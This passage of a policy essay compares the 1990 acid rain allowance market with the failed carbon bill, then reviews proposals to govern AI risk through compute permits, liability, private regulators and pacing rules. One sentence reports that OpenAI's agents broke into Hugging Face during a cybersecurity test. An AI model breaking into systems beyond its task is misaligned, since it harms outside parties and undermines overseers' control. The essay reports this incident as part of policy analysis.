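The change in the Republican Party began soon after George H. W. Bush signed the clean air law. The party's average League score did not rise above 30 after 1990, at least through 2010, and was soon below 20 in most years.

Bush got little political reward for the law. He had also created 57 wildlife refuges, added more than a million acres to the national parks and signed the 1992 climate treaty in Rio de Janeiro. Yet no environmental advocacy group endorsed him for reelection that year. His opponent, Bill Clinton, was governor of Arkansas, which then ranked last among the states for environmental protection.

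Former officials and advocates still disagreed about this at the Harvard workshop almost twenty years later. Some who had worked in Bush's White House thought the snub was a major reason Republicans gave up on environmental voters, having concluded that no policy would win over the advocacy groups. Others blamed the party's own record, citing eight years of hostility under Reagan and Bush's Council on Competitiveness, which spent his last two years in office trying to delay and weaken the rules that carried out the 1990 law.

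The second account fits the dates better, because the council was already at work before the groups had to choose a candidate. The first comes from people whose president the groups had rejected, but it may still describe how Republican strategists felt, and politicians have less reason to cast a vote if they expect no credit for it. Neither account covers everything that changed in those years. Skocpol cites research by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, who argue that after the Soviet Union broke up, conservatives came to see international environmental agreements as a new threat to American sovereignty.

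### Doubt and the Tea Party

Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman also collected 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that questioned environmental problems. For 130 of them, a conservative think tank was the publisher or had ties to the author. The number of such books rose sharply in the 1990s. This doesn't prove that the books changed legislators' minds, but it does show an organized effort to make climate science look unsettled.

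Public concern about climate change nonetheless rose for a time. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about it went from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, after the release of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. The share then fell, well before the financial crisis and before Obama took office.

Skocpol blames conservative media, above all Fox News, which ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. The political scientist Frederick Mayer found that in February 2007 Fox reported a major United Nations assessment straightforwardly, then within hours began to describe climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause. The timing is suggestive, but Fox's audience was already conservative. A statistical study by Robert Brulle and colleagues found that politicians' statements and votes had the largest effect on public concern, and that media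 coverage had no independent effect. Skocpol replies that people hear politicians through the media. Some people may also have doubted the science because they disliked the remedies, an idea psychologists have tested in experiments.

The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began in February 2009 and grew to about 900 local groups. Its members opposed cap-and-trade and challenged Republicans who compromised with Democrats. At public meetings in the summer of 2009, they shouted down House members over Waxman–Markey and health insurance. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost the Republican nomination in May 2010, and McCain faced a primary challenge from a conservative radio host.

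These pressures help explain why Republican senators who had once supported a carbon market abandoned it. They explain less about the House, where nearly every Republican had voted against the bill before the summer protests. Mike Castle of Delaware, a Republican supporter of cap-and-trade, also lost a primary, but only in September, after Reid had given up on a Senate bill.

### Skocpol's case against the insider bargain

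Skocpol argues that supporters of the carbon bill copied the wrong part of the 1990 success. In 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund and other large groups joined more than two dozen corporations in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a detailed plan. The environmental groups expected the companies to bring Republican votes, as they remembered business and environmentalists coming together over acid rain.

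The companies had less at stake in the deal than the environmental groups. A corporation could bargain for favorable terms inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they repeatedly made concessions on free allowances and on offsets, which let a polluter count emission cuts made elsewhere. When the companies failed to win over Republican senators, the groups had no organized public support to turn to.

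She compares this with the campaign for health insurance. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years, much of it on organizing in dozens of states. When Brown's victory in Massachusetts nearly ended the health bill, local members pressed House Democrats to finish it. Gore's climate organization alone spent $80 million to $100 million a year, mostly on advertising with a vague message.

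The comparison with the health bill supports Skocpol's point about organizing, but it can't show that organizing would have saved the carbon bill. The health bill passed with Democratic votes alone, while the carbon bill needed Republican votes to replace those of coal-state Democrats. By Skocpol's account, those Republicans feared their primary voters and donors, and a coalition of unions and environmentalists was unlikely to sway either group.

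The journalist David Roberts largely agreed with her in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*. He too thought that the radicalization of the Republican Party was the main cause, and that environmentalists had mistaken favorable polls for committed supporters. He also accepted her argument that Obama could not have rescued the bill, though many environmentalists blamed him for putting health insurance first. But he thought she exaggerated how naive the environmental groups had been, since few people in 2006 foresaw the Tea Party. He also gave more weight to luck. He believed the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised the same strategy.

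He is probably right about the filibuster, since the House had already passed the bill and Democrats held a large Senate majority. Without it, though, the law would have passed almost entirely on one party's votes, which was not the partnership's purpose.

The activist Bill McKibben objected to the goal itself. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, he argued that getting a bill through Congress was at best half of what was needed, because a small carbon price would do far less than it could have done a decade or two earlier. He might have seen little value in a bill modest enough to attract Republicans.

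Others wanted "cap and dividend", under which the government would sell the permits and send the money to the public in equal shares. Mike Tidwell, who ran a climate group in the Chesapeake region, told a 2013 symposium that conservative Nebraska farmers did not "get" cap-and-trade but did get cap and dividend, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). This was one campaigner's impression from talks in church basements. A 2010 Senate bill would have charged for carbon and returned the money to citizens, but it came late, no national coalition campaigned for it, and it never reached a vote.

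## Whether the market instrument won over opponents

In 2012, after cap-and-trade for carbon had failed, Chan and colleagues still credited the 1990 allowance plan with helping to produce a consensus among Bush officials, lawmakers and many of the companies that would have to pay. This could mean that without the market, Congress would have passed no acid rain law or one with a smaller cut, that Bush would not have backed the law, or that conservatives in Congress would have voted against it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, so each should be judged separately.

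A fair test would compare the law with a hypothetical 1990 bill, considered under the same president and congressional leaders, that set an emission limit for each old power plant instead of creating allowances. Nobody can run that comparison, but the historical record offers some partial substitutes.

### A law of some kind

Congress had passed two major clean air laws in the previous twenty years. Both relied on prescriptive rules and won large majorities. The table gives each chamber's vote on its own version of the bill.

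| Year | Main new federal rule for power plants | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Emission limit for new plants | 374–1 | 73–0 |
| 1977 | Stricter standard that in effect required scrubbers at new plants | 326–49 | 73–7 |
| 1990 | National cap with tradable allowances | 401–21 | 89–11 |

The two parties could agree on clean air without a market instrument. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the 1970 law, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed the 1977 one. Even if all 49 votes against the 1977 bill came from the roughly 140 House Republicans, about two-thirds of them did not oppose it.

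But the earlier laws required much less of the places that later resisted acid rain controls. Joskow and Schmalensee write that the 1977 law and the EPA standard that followed satisfied environmentalists, high-sulfur coal interests and Midwestern utilities, because the new costs fell on plants not yet built. A conventional bill in 1990 would have imposed costs on the old plants in Ohio and Indiana. The 1977 majority is therefore a poor guide to whether such a bill would have passed.

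The rest of the 1990 law is a better guide, because the same members voted on it on the same day. Most of its other titles relied on conventional rules. The acid rain program accounted for about $6 billion of the Senate bill's expected cost of $20 billion a year. Conservatives may have accepted the rest for the sake of the acid rain market, but that would have been a large concession, since the other $14 billion came mostly from conventional regulation.

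Changes in leadership explain the timing of the 1990 Amendments better than the choice of instrument does. Bush replaced Reagan as president, Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader, and Dingell made his deal on car exhaust. Byrd still controlled the Senate floor in 1987, and he would have had more reason to block a permit market than he had to block Mitchell's bill.

The best argument that the market helped pass the law concerns cost. According to Chan and colleagues, the Senate environment committee had a history of approving bills that were not centrist enough to survive a filibuster. Mitchell's party was split by region, so he could not count on 60 votes without the White House. Bush wrote in January 1990 that he would sign only a bill that met "five tests of balance and reasonableness". The most important was that it cost no more than $20 billion a year, give or take 5 percent.

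That left about $1 billion of slack. EPA's consultants had estimated in 1989 that cutting nine million tons under conventional rules would cost roughly $3 billion a year more than under trading. Without trading, Mitchell would have had to offset that extra cost by weakening the smog or toxic chemicals titles, or by settling for less on acid rain. The Senate's vote of 89 to 11 that April does not reflect this difficulty, because senators voted after the bargain was done.

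Even so, a flexible rule would have saved some of the same money. The House bill of 1986 would have let each state choose the cheapest way to cut emissions. Congress would probably have passed an acid rain law in 1990 or soon after even without a permit market.

### Two million more tons

The argument that trading made a deeper cut possible is stronger. Chan and colleagues doubt that either the White House or Congress would have accepted a cut of ten million tons without trading, and their argument is more convincing for the White House than for Congress.

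Bush's advisers recommended a cut of eight million tons, and supporters of a ten-million-ton cut could use trading to answer concerns about cost. EPA's consultants estimated that the average ton would cost about twice as much to cut under conventional rules as under trading. On those figures, cutting ten million tons with trading would have cost less than cutting eight million without it, even if the last two million tons had cost twice the average.

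The estimated savings probably made ten million tons defensible inside the White House, but they may not have been why Bush wanted that number. People who took part in the decision told the 2011 workshop that rough sketches of costs and benefits had far more influence than the formal analysis. The number also appealed for reasons unrelated to trading, such as having two digits.

Congress needed less persuading, because many members clearly wanted a cut of about ten million tons before anyone offered them a permit market. The 1986 House bill, which had 162 sponsors, called for a cut of that size and included no such market. Mitchell's bill called for about the same cut as Bush's and got through committee in 1987. Neither bill reached a floor vote, so nobody knows whether a majority would have accepted the cost.

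Trading also affected the depth of the cut in a less noticed way. EDF insisted on a fixed total for emissions, which the White House's first draft had lacked. The fixed total mattered because coal-fired generation grew 25 percent between 1990 and 2004. If the government had instead set emission rates that would have produced 8.95 million tons at the 1990 level of generation, and every plant had kept to its rate, emissions would have risen to about 11.2 million tons. That increase is larger than the difference between an eight-million-ton and a ten-million-ton cut.

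(A government can cap emissions without letting anyone trade, and several bills in the 1980s set limits for whole states. But Bush's officials had not planned a cap, and they accepted one because a permit market needs it.)

Winning support for deeper emissions cuts may have been the most valuable thing the market did. A later estimate put the health damage from power-plant SO2 in 2002 at about $12,000 a ton. If that is roughly right, cutting an extra two million tons a year was worth about $24 billion annually, many times the cost of the entire program.

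### Bush's backing

Bush committed to acting before he had a plan. He promised a cut of "millions of tons" in August 1988, and on February 9, 1989, he told Congress that "the time for study alone has passed, and the time for action is now." He announced the permit market four months later. During the campaign he had spoken of looking to the marketplace, but his promise did not depend on a market approach.

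A market-based approach did suit Bush. Chan and colleagues point out that the Reagan administration, in which he was vice president, had deregulated airlines, oil products and trucking. They add that the collapse of the Soviet Union had exposed the limits of command-and-control government. The collapse cannot have influenced the decision, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than a year after Bush signed the law.

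Yet Bush also proposed and signed technology standards for toxic chemicals and tighter limits on car exhaust. When he threatened a veto, he objected to the bill's cost. Chan and colleagues' description of the letter gives no sign that he would have refused a conventional acid rain program that met his cost ceiling.

The market instrument more plausibly affected how hard Bush's administration fought. It gave him an environmental policy he could present as his own and as a break from both Reagan and the Democrats. It also gave Gray and Grady a reply to colleagues such as Sununu, who thought the cap would wreck the economy. With a conventional bill, the skeptics in the White House would have been in a stronger position, and Bush might have cut his promise to the six-million-ton option. This is an inference from who argued for what, because no document shows Bush making his support conditional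 on trading.

### Conservatives in Congress

If the market won over opponents of regulation, some member of Congress should have rejected a rule and then accepted a market program that cost about the same. Chan and colleagues name no such member, although many of the people who designed and promoted the program attended their workshop.

One participant said that members of the House energy subcommittee, which handled the trading proposal first, worried about electricity bills in their districts but were not reflexively opposed to environmental regulation. They were open to cutting SO2 if their constituents got a "fair" deal. Free allowances could ease the worry about bills, but so could a subsidy or a national electricity tax.

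Chan and colleagues think the free allowances were critical for gaining the support, "or at least the acquiescence", of Midwestern power companies and their representatives. "Acquiescence" is apt because the dirtiest states ended up with fewer Phase II allowances than simpler formulas would have given them. Giving allowances away probably softened the opposition of companies that would otherwise have had to buy them, but that is different from making regulation acceptable to conservatives on principle.

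The no votes also count against the claim that the market instrument won over opponents. The final Senate vote was 89 to 10, with five Republicans and five Democrats opposed. In the spring, the Republican opponents had included Jesse Helms, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop, who were among the conservatives a market was supposed to reassure. They may have liked the acid rain title and voted no because of the others, but then the market was not attractive enough to outweigh the rest of the bill.

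Many Republicans who voted yes did not need the market instrument to persuade them. Republicans from New York and Massachusetts had led the push for controls in 1986. Others were voting for a Republican president's bill, which he had phoned senators to protect. The 39 Republican yes votes in the Senate that spring cannot show how many of those senators cared about the instrument, and Congress never held a recorded vote on replacing allowances with ordinary rules.

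Trading also drew opposition, mainly from environmental groups and Democrats. Chan and colleagues call this ironic in light of the carbon debate and compare EDF's support for Bush's plan to Nixon's visit to China.

EDF's support partly reflects the trouble that emissions trading caused, rather than its ability to build a coalition. Bush needed an environmental group's support because his method offended other environmental groups. A conventional bill for the same cut would not have needed defending against the charge of selling a right to pollute. EDF's backing helps to explain how trading survived in a Democratic Congress, but not why any opponent of acid rain controls would have changed sides.

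### When the remedy changes the belief

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies, three of them on environmental problems, using surveys and experiments. They concluded that Republicans' greater skepticism about environmental science may come partly from a conflict between their values and the most commonly discussed remedies.

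In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the remedy relied on the free market, for instance through innovative green technology, 55 percent did. Democrats' answers did not vary with the remedy.

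In the fourth study, which dealt with crime, people who supported gun control showed the same kind of skepticism, so the tendency is not limited to conservatives. Troy Campbell, one of the researchers, explained in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

The difference of 33 percentage points is large, but the researchers measured belief in a forecast, not support for a law. They also did not compare a permit market with a conventional rule. An economist would call a carbon tax a market-based instrument, but this experiment treated it as regulation. Its market remedy was closer to encouraging new technology, which need not limit anyone's emissions. It is unclear whether respondents would have seen cap-and-trade as a market remedy or as regulation, and the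 answer may depend on the year. Bush's supporters presented it as a market in 1989, and opponents of the carbon bill called it a tax twenty years later.

Framing effects of this kind also do not always hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. In *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce a finding that conservatives care more about the environment when they compare its present state with the past instead of the future. Their two large studies found limited and inconsistent evidence for the effect. They tested a different technique, so the result is not direct evidence against Campbell and Kay, but it is a reason to want repeated tests of solution aversion before relying on the size of the gap.

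The timing of the acid rain debate gives little support to solution aversion as an explanation. Opponents in the 1980s did argue that the science was too uncertain, and that argument had little influence in 1990, after a market had been proposed. But Bush promised a large cut in August 1988, before he had chosen a remedy. The coal states also had a more ordinary motive for doubt, since they were going to pay.

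### Labels and sponsors

The name of a remedy can affect support for it even when its cost stays the same. David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, had 898 Americans choose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which carried a surcharge for its carbon dioxide. The surcharge was described to some people as a tax and to others as an offset. Republicans and independents were less likely to choose the option with the surcharge when it was called a tax, but the label did not change Democrats' choices. The researchers think the word "tax" leads some people to think first of reasons not to pay.

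This is the closest experimental match to the 2009 fight over "cap-and-tax." It suggests that opponents chose an effective label, and also why "allowance trading" was a useful phrase for a Republican White House in 1989, though few voters had heard it then.

The party proposing a remedy may matter more than the remedy's name. In 2014, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman described a carbon plan to 1,056 people on a national panel, as reported in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018). They randomly assigned people to read about either cap-and-trade or a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which returns the money by cutting other taxes. Half the versions had House Democrats proposing the plan and House Republicans opposing it, and the rest reversed the parties. People rated their support from −3 to +3.

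| Who proposed the plan | Average support among Democrats | Average support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | 1.45 | −0.07 |
| House Republicans | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Changing the sponsor shifted support by 0.74 points among Republicans and 0.60 among Democrats. Changing the instrument shifted it by about 0.33 points overall, in favor of the carbon tax. This shift was similar in both parties, so it did not narrow the gap between them. The carbon tax did better despite the word "tax," perhaps because the description promised tax cuts in return.

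Both plans put a price on carbon, and nobody read about a conventional rule, so the experiment can't show whether Republicans prefer a market to command-and-control regulation. It does show that past advocacy by conservative politicians and economists for one market plan did not make it more appealing to Republicans than the other.

In the table, both parties' averages were clearly positive only when Republicans proposed the plan. Democrats liked a Republican carbon plan somewhat less than their own party's, but they still liked it more than Republicans did. The situation in 1990 was similar, with a Republican president proposing environmental controls to a Democratic Congress, and his sponsorship would have helped a bill of conventional rules too. The effect was probably smaller then, because the parties were much less hostile than in 2014. Still, Bush's sponsorship explains the Republican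 votes at least as well as the permits do.

### Survey respondents and members of Congress

Survey effects cannot establish how a senator would have voted on a different bill. Survey respondents react once to a short description, and their answer has no consequences for them. Members of Congress have staff who can work out who pays, leaders who can offer favors, and months to bargain over the text. Experiments of this kind do not include concessions such as the 40,000 extra allowances for Florida. An average across a national panel is also little guide to the views of one state's coal miners.

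Surveys can show what pressure members of Congress would face if voters noticed the issue. Van Boven and colleagues asked people whether they would e-mail their representative in support of the plan. When Democrats proposed it, 43 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said yes. When Republicans proposed it, 30 percent of each party did. A Republican member would therefore hear less support from his own voters for a Democratic plan than for the same plan proposed by Republicans.

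He might also misread them. Respondents guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic plan at −0.82, but the actual figure was close to neutral. Van Boven and colleagues think politicians may misjudge their fellow politicians in the same way, but the study did not measure this.

They also interviewed four former members of Congress, including Tim Wirth, the Democrat behind Project 88. Wirth said members vote "based on where their constituents are," not mainly on what they believe. If he is right, an experiment on voters is evidence about Congress, but only on issues that voters follow. Hardly anyone outside the utilities followed allowances in 1990, so voters could not have rewarded a senator for choosing them. If the market instrument won anyone over, it must have been the politicians themselves, their staffs and the companies that lobbied them.

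Four interviews are a small sample, and all four people had been involved in climate policy. But one of them, Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, is the sort of conservative the political claim is about. In his first years in the House, he called climate change "hooey" without having looked into the science, because Al Gore was for it. He looked for a remedy that conservatives might accept only after his family persuaded him that the problem was real. He then proposed a carbon tax offset by payroll tax cuts.

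Solution aversion would predict the opposite order, in which a more agreeable remedy leads to belief in the problem. Inglis voted against the Waxman–Markey bill in 2009 and called it "a big tax increase", so the form of the remedy mattered to him. It mattered less to Republican primary voters, who voted him out by a wide margin in 2010. Inglis blamed his defeat on "various heresies", including saying that climate change was real and that people should do something about it.

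## Proposals for market-based remedies to AI risk

The SO2 program gave economists a working example of a national emissions limit with tradable allowances, and by 2026 several writers had proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Some worry about electricity use and a few companies dominating the industry. Others worry about catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control.

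Most of the permit schemes count compute, the computing power used for AI, measured in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Developers use it mainly for training, which adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026) estimates that the largest training runs used close to 10²⁷ operations and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about as many each year for inference.

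### Permits for training runs

The proposal most like the 1990 program comes from Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would obtain permits, some at auction, and could trade them.

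Independent evaluators would also help set a multiplier on the permits each developer needs, so that a developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer than a careless one for the same run. Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, since he does not think a regulator has to watch every run as it happens. He would spend the auction money on auditors and evaluation in countries short of both.

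Christoph gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ operations at a multiplier of 1, and the regulator issues 600 permits for the year. Developers A and B each plan a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and a permit costs $1 million.

| Developer | Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 200 | $200 million |
| B, with its present safeguards | 1.5 | 600 | $600 million |
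| B, with better safeguards | 1.0 | 400 | $400 million |

With B's present safeguards the two runs need 800 permits, which exceeds the cap. With better safeguards they need exactly 600. The improvement saves B $200 million, so B will make it if it costs less than that. If the regulator had given A and B 300 free permits each, A would have 100 to sell and B would buy them.

The cap in this example limits compute weighted by the evaluators' judgment, rather than total compute. The 600 permits allow 4 × 10²⁷ operations at a multiplier of 1.5 and three times as many at 0.5. An error in the evaluators' judgment would not show up in the accounts. If A deserved a multiplier of 1, it should have held 400 permits instead of 200. The weighted total would then be 800, a third over the cap, although both companies had complied.

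Christoph argues that bank regulators already manage this by requiring banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. He concludes from their experience, and from carbon markets, that imperfect pricing is better than none. The banking comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks bought huge amounts of mortgage securities that carried low risk weights after rating agencies wrongly graded them as very safe.

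### Caps on inference and on chips

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system to cut AI's energy use and help universities and small companies compete, though they also argue that a less concentrated industry would be safer. Their scheme would cover only inference, because they fear that a cap on all compute would damage research.

The regulator would give each large company free allowances, measured in units of power. It would set the amount by multiplying the company's recent computing by a benchmark for energy use per operation, then by a factor that it could lower to punish violations or monopolistic behavior. A company that needed less energy per operation than the benchmark would have spare allowances to sell or save.

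Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would run fewer operations under this system. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a running cost of *a* per operation and chooses to run (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly more computing reduces errors. If allowances for one operation cost *b*, then *a* + *b* replaces *a* in the formula. When *k* is 1 and *b* equals *a*, the company runs 29 percent fewer operations.

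A tax of *b* would have the same effect, so the proof is not specific to trading. The proof also treats a company's free allowances as fixed, but the allocation formula grants more to companies that do more computing. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten every year, but the total number of allowances could still rise as the industry grows. If inference became more expensive while training stayed exempt, companies would have a reason to move chips from serving customers to training stronger models, the opposite of what people worried about catastrophe want.

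The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Under the plan, as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their production of compute and robots and auction permits. Companies could trade the permits, and the public would receive the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

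According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, production in the scenario could grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, a robot permit costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000. The dividend matters because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

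*Redistributive Policies* treats the plan as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The tax would be harder to evade than an ordinary one because companies would have to pay before building anything. In 1990, by contrast, Congress gave allowances away.

The reviewer largely endorses Plan A but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because countries would argue about what counts as a robot and whether to set caps by population. The reviewer also sees some risk that Democrats would demand a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. Trading permits would not settle that dispute, which is about how many permits to issue rather than who holds them.

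### Liability and insurance

Another group of proposals would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The law professor Gabriel Weil set out the best-known version in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI activities, so the developer would pay however careful it had been. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for ways to prevent them, including ways no regulator has thought of.

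No company could pay for the worst accidents, so Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and having courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been far worse.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million, but the developer would go bankrupt and could not pay for the damage. A court could make the developer face that expected cost in advance by adding $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens, which is $100 million divided by the accident's 1 in 100 chance.

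This prices danger more directly than a compute permit does and doesn't require counting operations. But it works only if small accidents happen first and courts can judge how close each came to disaster. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, the developer has paid nothing beforehand except its insurance premiums. Insurers know what a car crash costs from millions of past claims, but they have almost no comparable record for advanced AI. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, objects that liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that only licensing, testing before release and the power to halt a project would work.

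### Regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on how often a model may give useful help with a listed kind of attack, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer above some size would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government would check their results and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

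Hadfield and Clark propose the scheme mainly because they think governments lack the skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme still needs a government that can recognize poor oversight. This is difficult for rare disasters, because a regulator's record might look excellent until one happens.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) suggests a voluntary version. Private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This conflicts with Weil's plan, which would increase developers' liability and rely on it to make them careful.

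Some executives prefer a single regulator. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would test the most capable models before release, and developers would pay for it. With only one regulator, developers could not shop for a lenient one, but no rival could develop better methods.

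### A plan without a market

The most detailed prescriptive alternative also comes from the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers four options, from the simplest to the most demanding. The project published it after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked governments, in an open letter, to prepare to slow the most advanced work.

1. Companies stop improving their most capable models for a time. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on inference for customers.
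2. Each company spends at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with deep access to the company check the shares.
3. Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors estimate the chance that each company's work will cause a catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a limit, perhaps 1 percent a month.

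Under the second option, a company could label ordinary research as safety work and count it toward the safety share. To discourage this, the plan would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

One percent a month is a very high limit. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but assumes in its illustration that the same work at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk.

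The fourth option sets the result companies must achieve and lets them choose the method. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, by monitoring its models more closely, or by using a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. In the SO2 program, Carlson and colleagues found that this kind of flexibility saved more than trading did, so a rule without a market may achieve much of what people admire in the 1990 law. The AI Futures Project calls the fourth option the best one if the government executes it well. But assessors would have to resist pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute share applies to everyone equally, though it slows progress most at the early stages, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is least useful.

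Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where more compute for safety research should come from. In the model, a developer starts with 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If customers give up about two months' worth of service and the developer spends the freed compute on safety early, the chance falls to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same change lowers it to 14 percent. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

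Which source of compute is cheaper depends on how much compute customers could use once the capability research was finished. This can differ between companies, so a uniform 25 percent minimum could cost them different amounts. Unequal costs made trading worthwhile for power plants. The AI Futures Project does not propose letting companies trade their safety shares, but its publication rule would make such trading easier than trading training permits, because everyone benefits from published safety research whichever company does it.

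Other recent proposals are also mostly prescriptive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that included safety tests with government power to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting danger thresholds in advance and then using them to "incentivize" companies to move resources away from the riskiest research, a term that could cover prices as well as rules.

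### How compute differs from sulfur

The SO2 market had several advantages that a compute market might lack. Regulators could measure the pollutant, a ton from one plant was a fair substitute for a ton from another, the cost of cutting emissions varied among many companies, and engineers already knew how to cut them.

Compute is easy to measure, and cloud companies already bill for it by the chip-hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that a regulator can count it before a developer trains a model, and that outsiders can verify the count.

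Compute is a worse measure of harm than SO2 emissions, because SO2 is the substance that turns into acid, while compute is only an ingredient of a dangerous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts risk. Some of the danger also comes after training. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, according to an August 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Permits for training runs would not have covered that test.

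Supporters reply that regulators have nothing better yet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), accept the criticisms but think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. They are most confident about using them for light requirements, such as registering a large model, where a mistake does little harm. For rules that restrict what companies may do, they call for careful cost-benefit analysis and adjustable criteria. A binding cap is such a rule, so their defense gives it only limited support.

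A cap would probably also weaken the link between compute and danger. Bornstein and Bedi write that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently, and that one of them, DeepSeek, matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. They take this as evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. But it also means that a company could comply with a permit scheme by training an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. A power plant that switched to cleaner coal, by contrast, used fewer allowances because it emitted less sulfur.

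*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends a mechanism for updating any compute threshold. A permit market would need such a mechanism even more, but frequent changes make permits hard to value, as SO2 traders found once EPA began trying to tighten the cap.

Saving permits for later years would also be riskier for compute than it was for SO2, because algorithms improve. A ton of SO2 did about the same harm in 2000 as in 1995, so utilities could safely save allowances, but a compute permit saved from 2027 could be used to train a much more capable model in 2030. A regulator would have to ban saving or reduce the value of old permits each year, and either rule would weaken the incentive to cut compute use early.

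Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that financial exchanges announced plans in 2026 for futures contracts on compute. Traders evidently expect to treat chip-hours as a commodity. That only requires each hour to be equally useful to buyers, whereas a regulator needs each hour to be equally dangerous, and the same hour could go to weather forecasting or to a model that writes cyberattacks.

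### Few traders, rivals and split workloads

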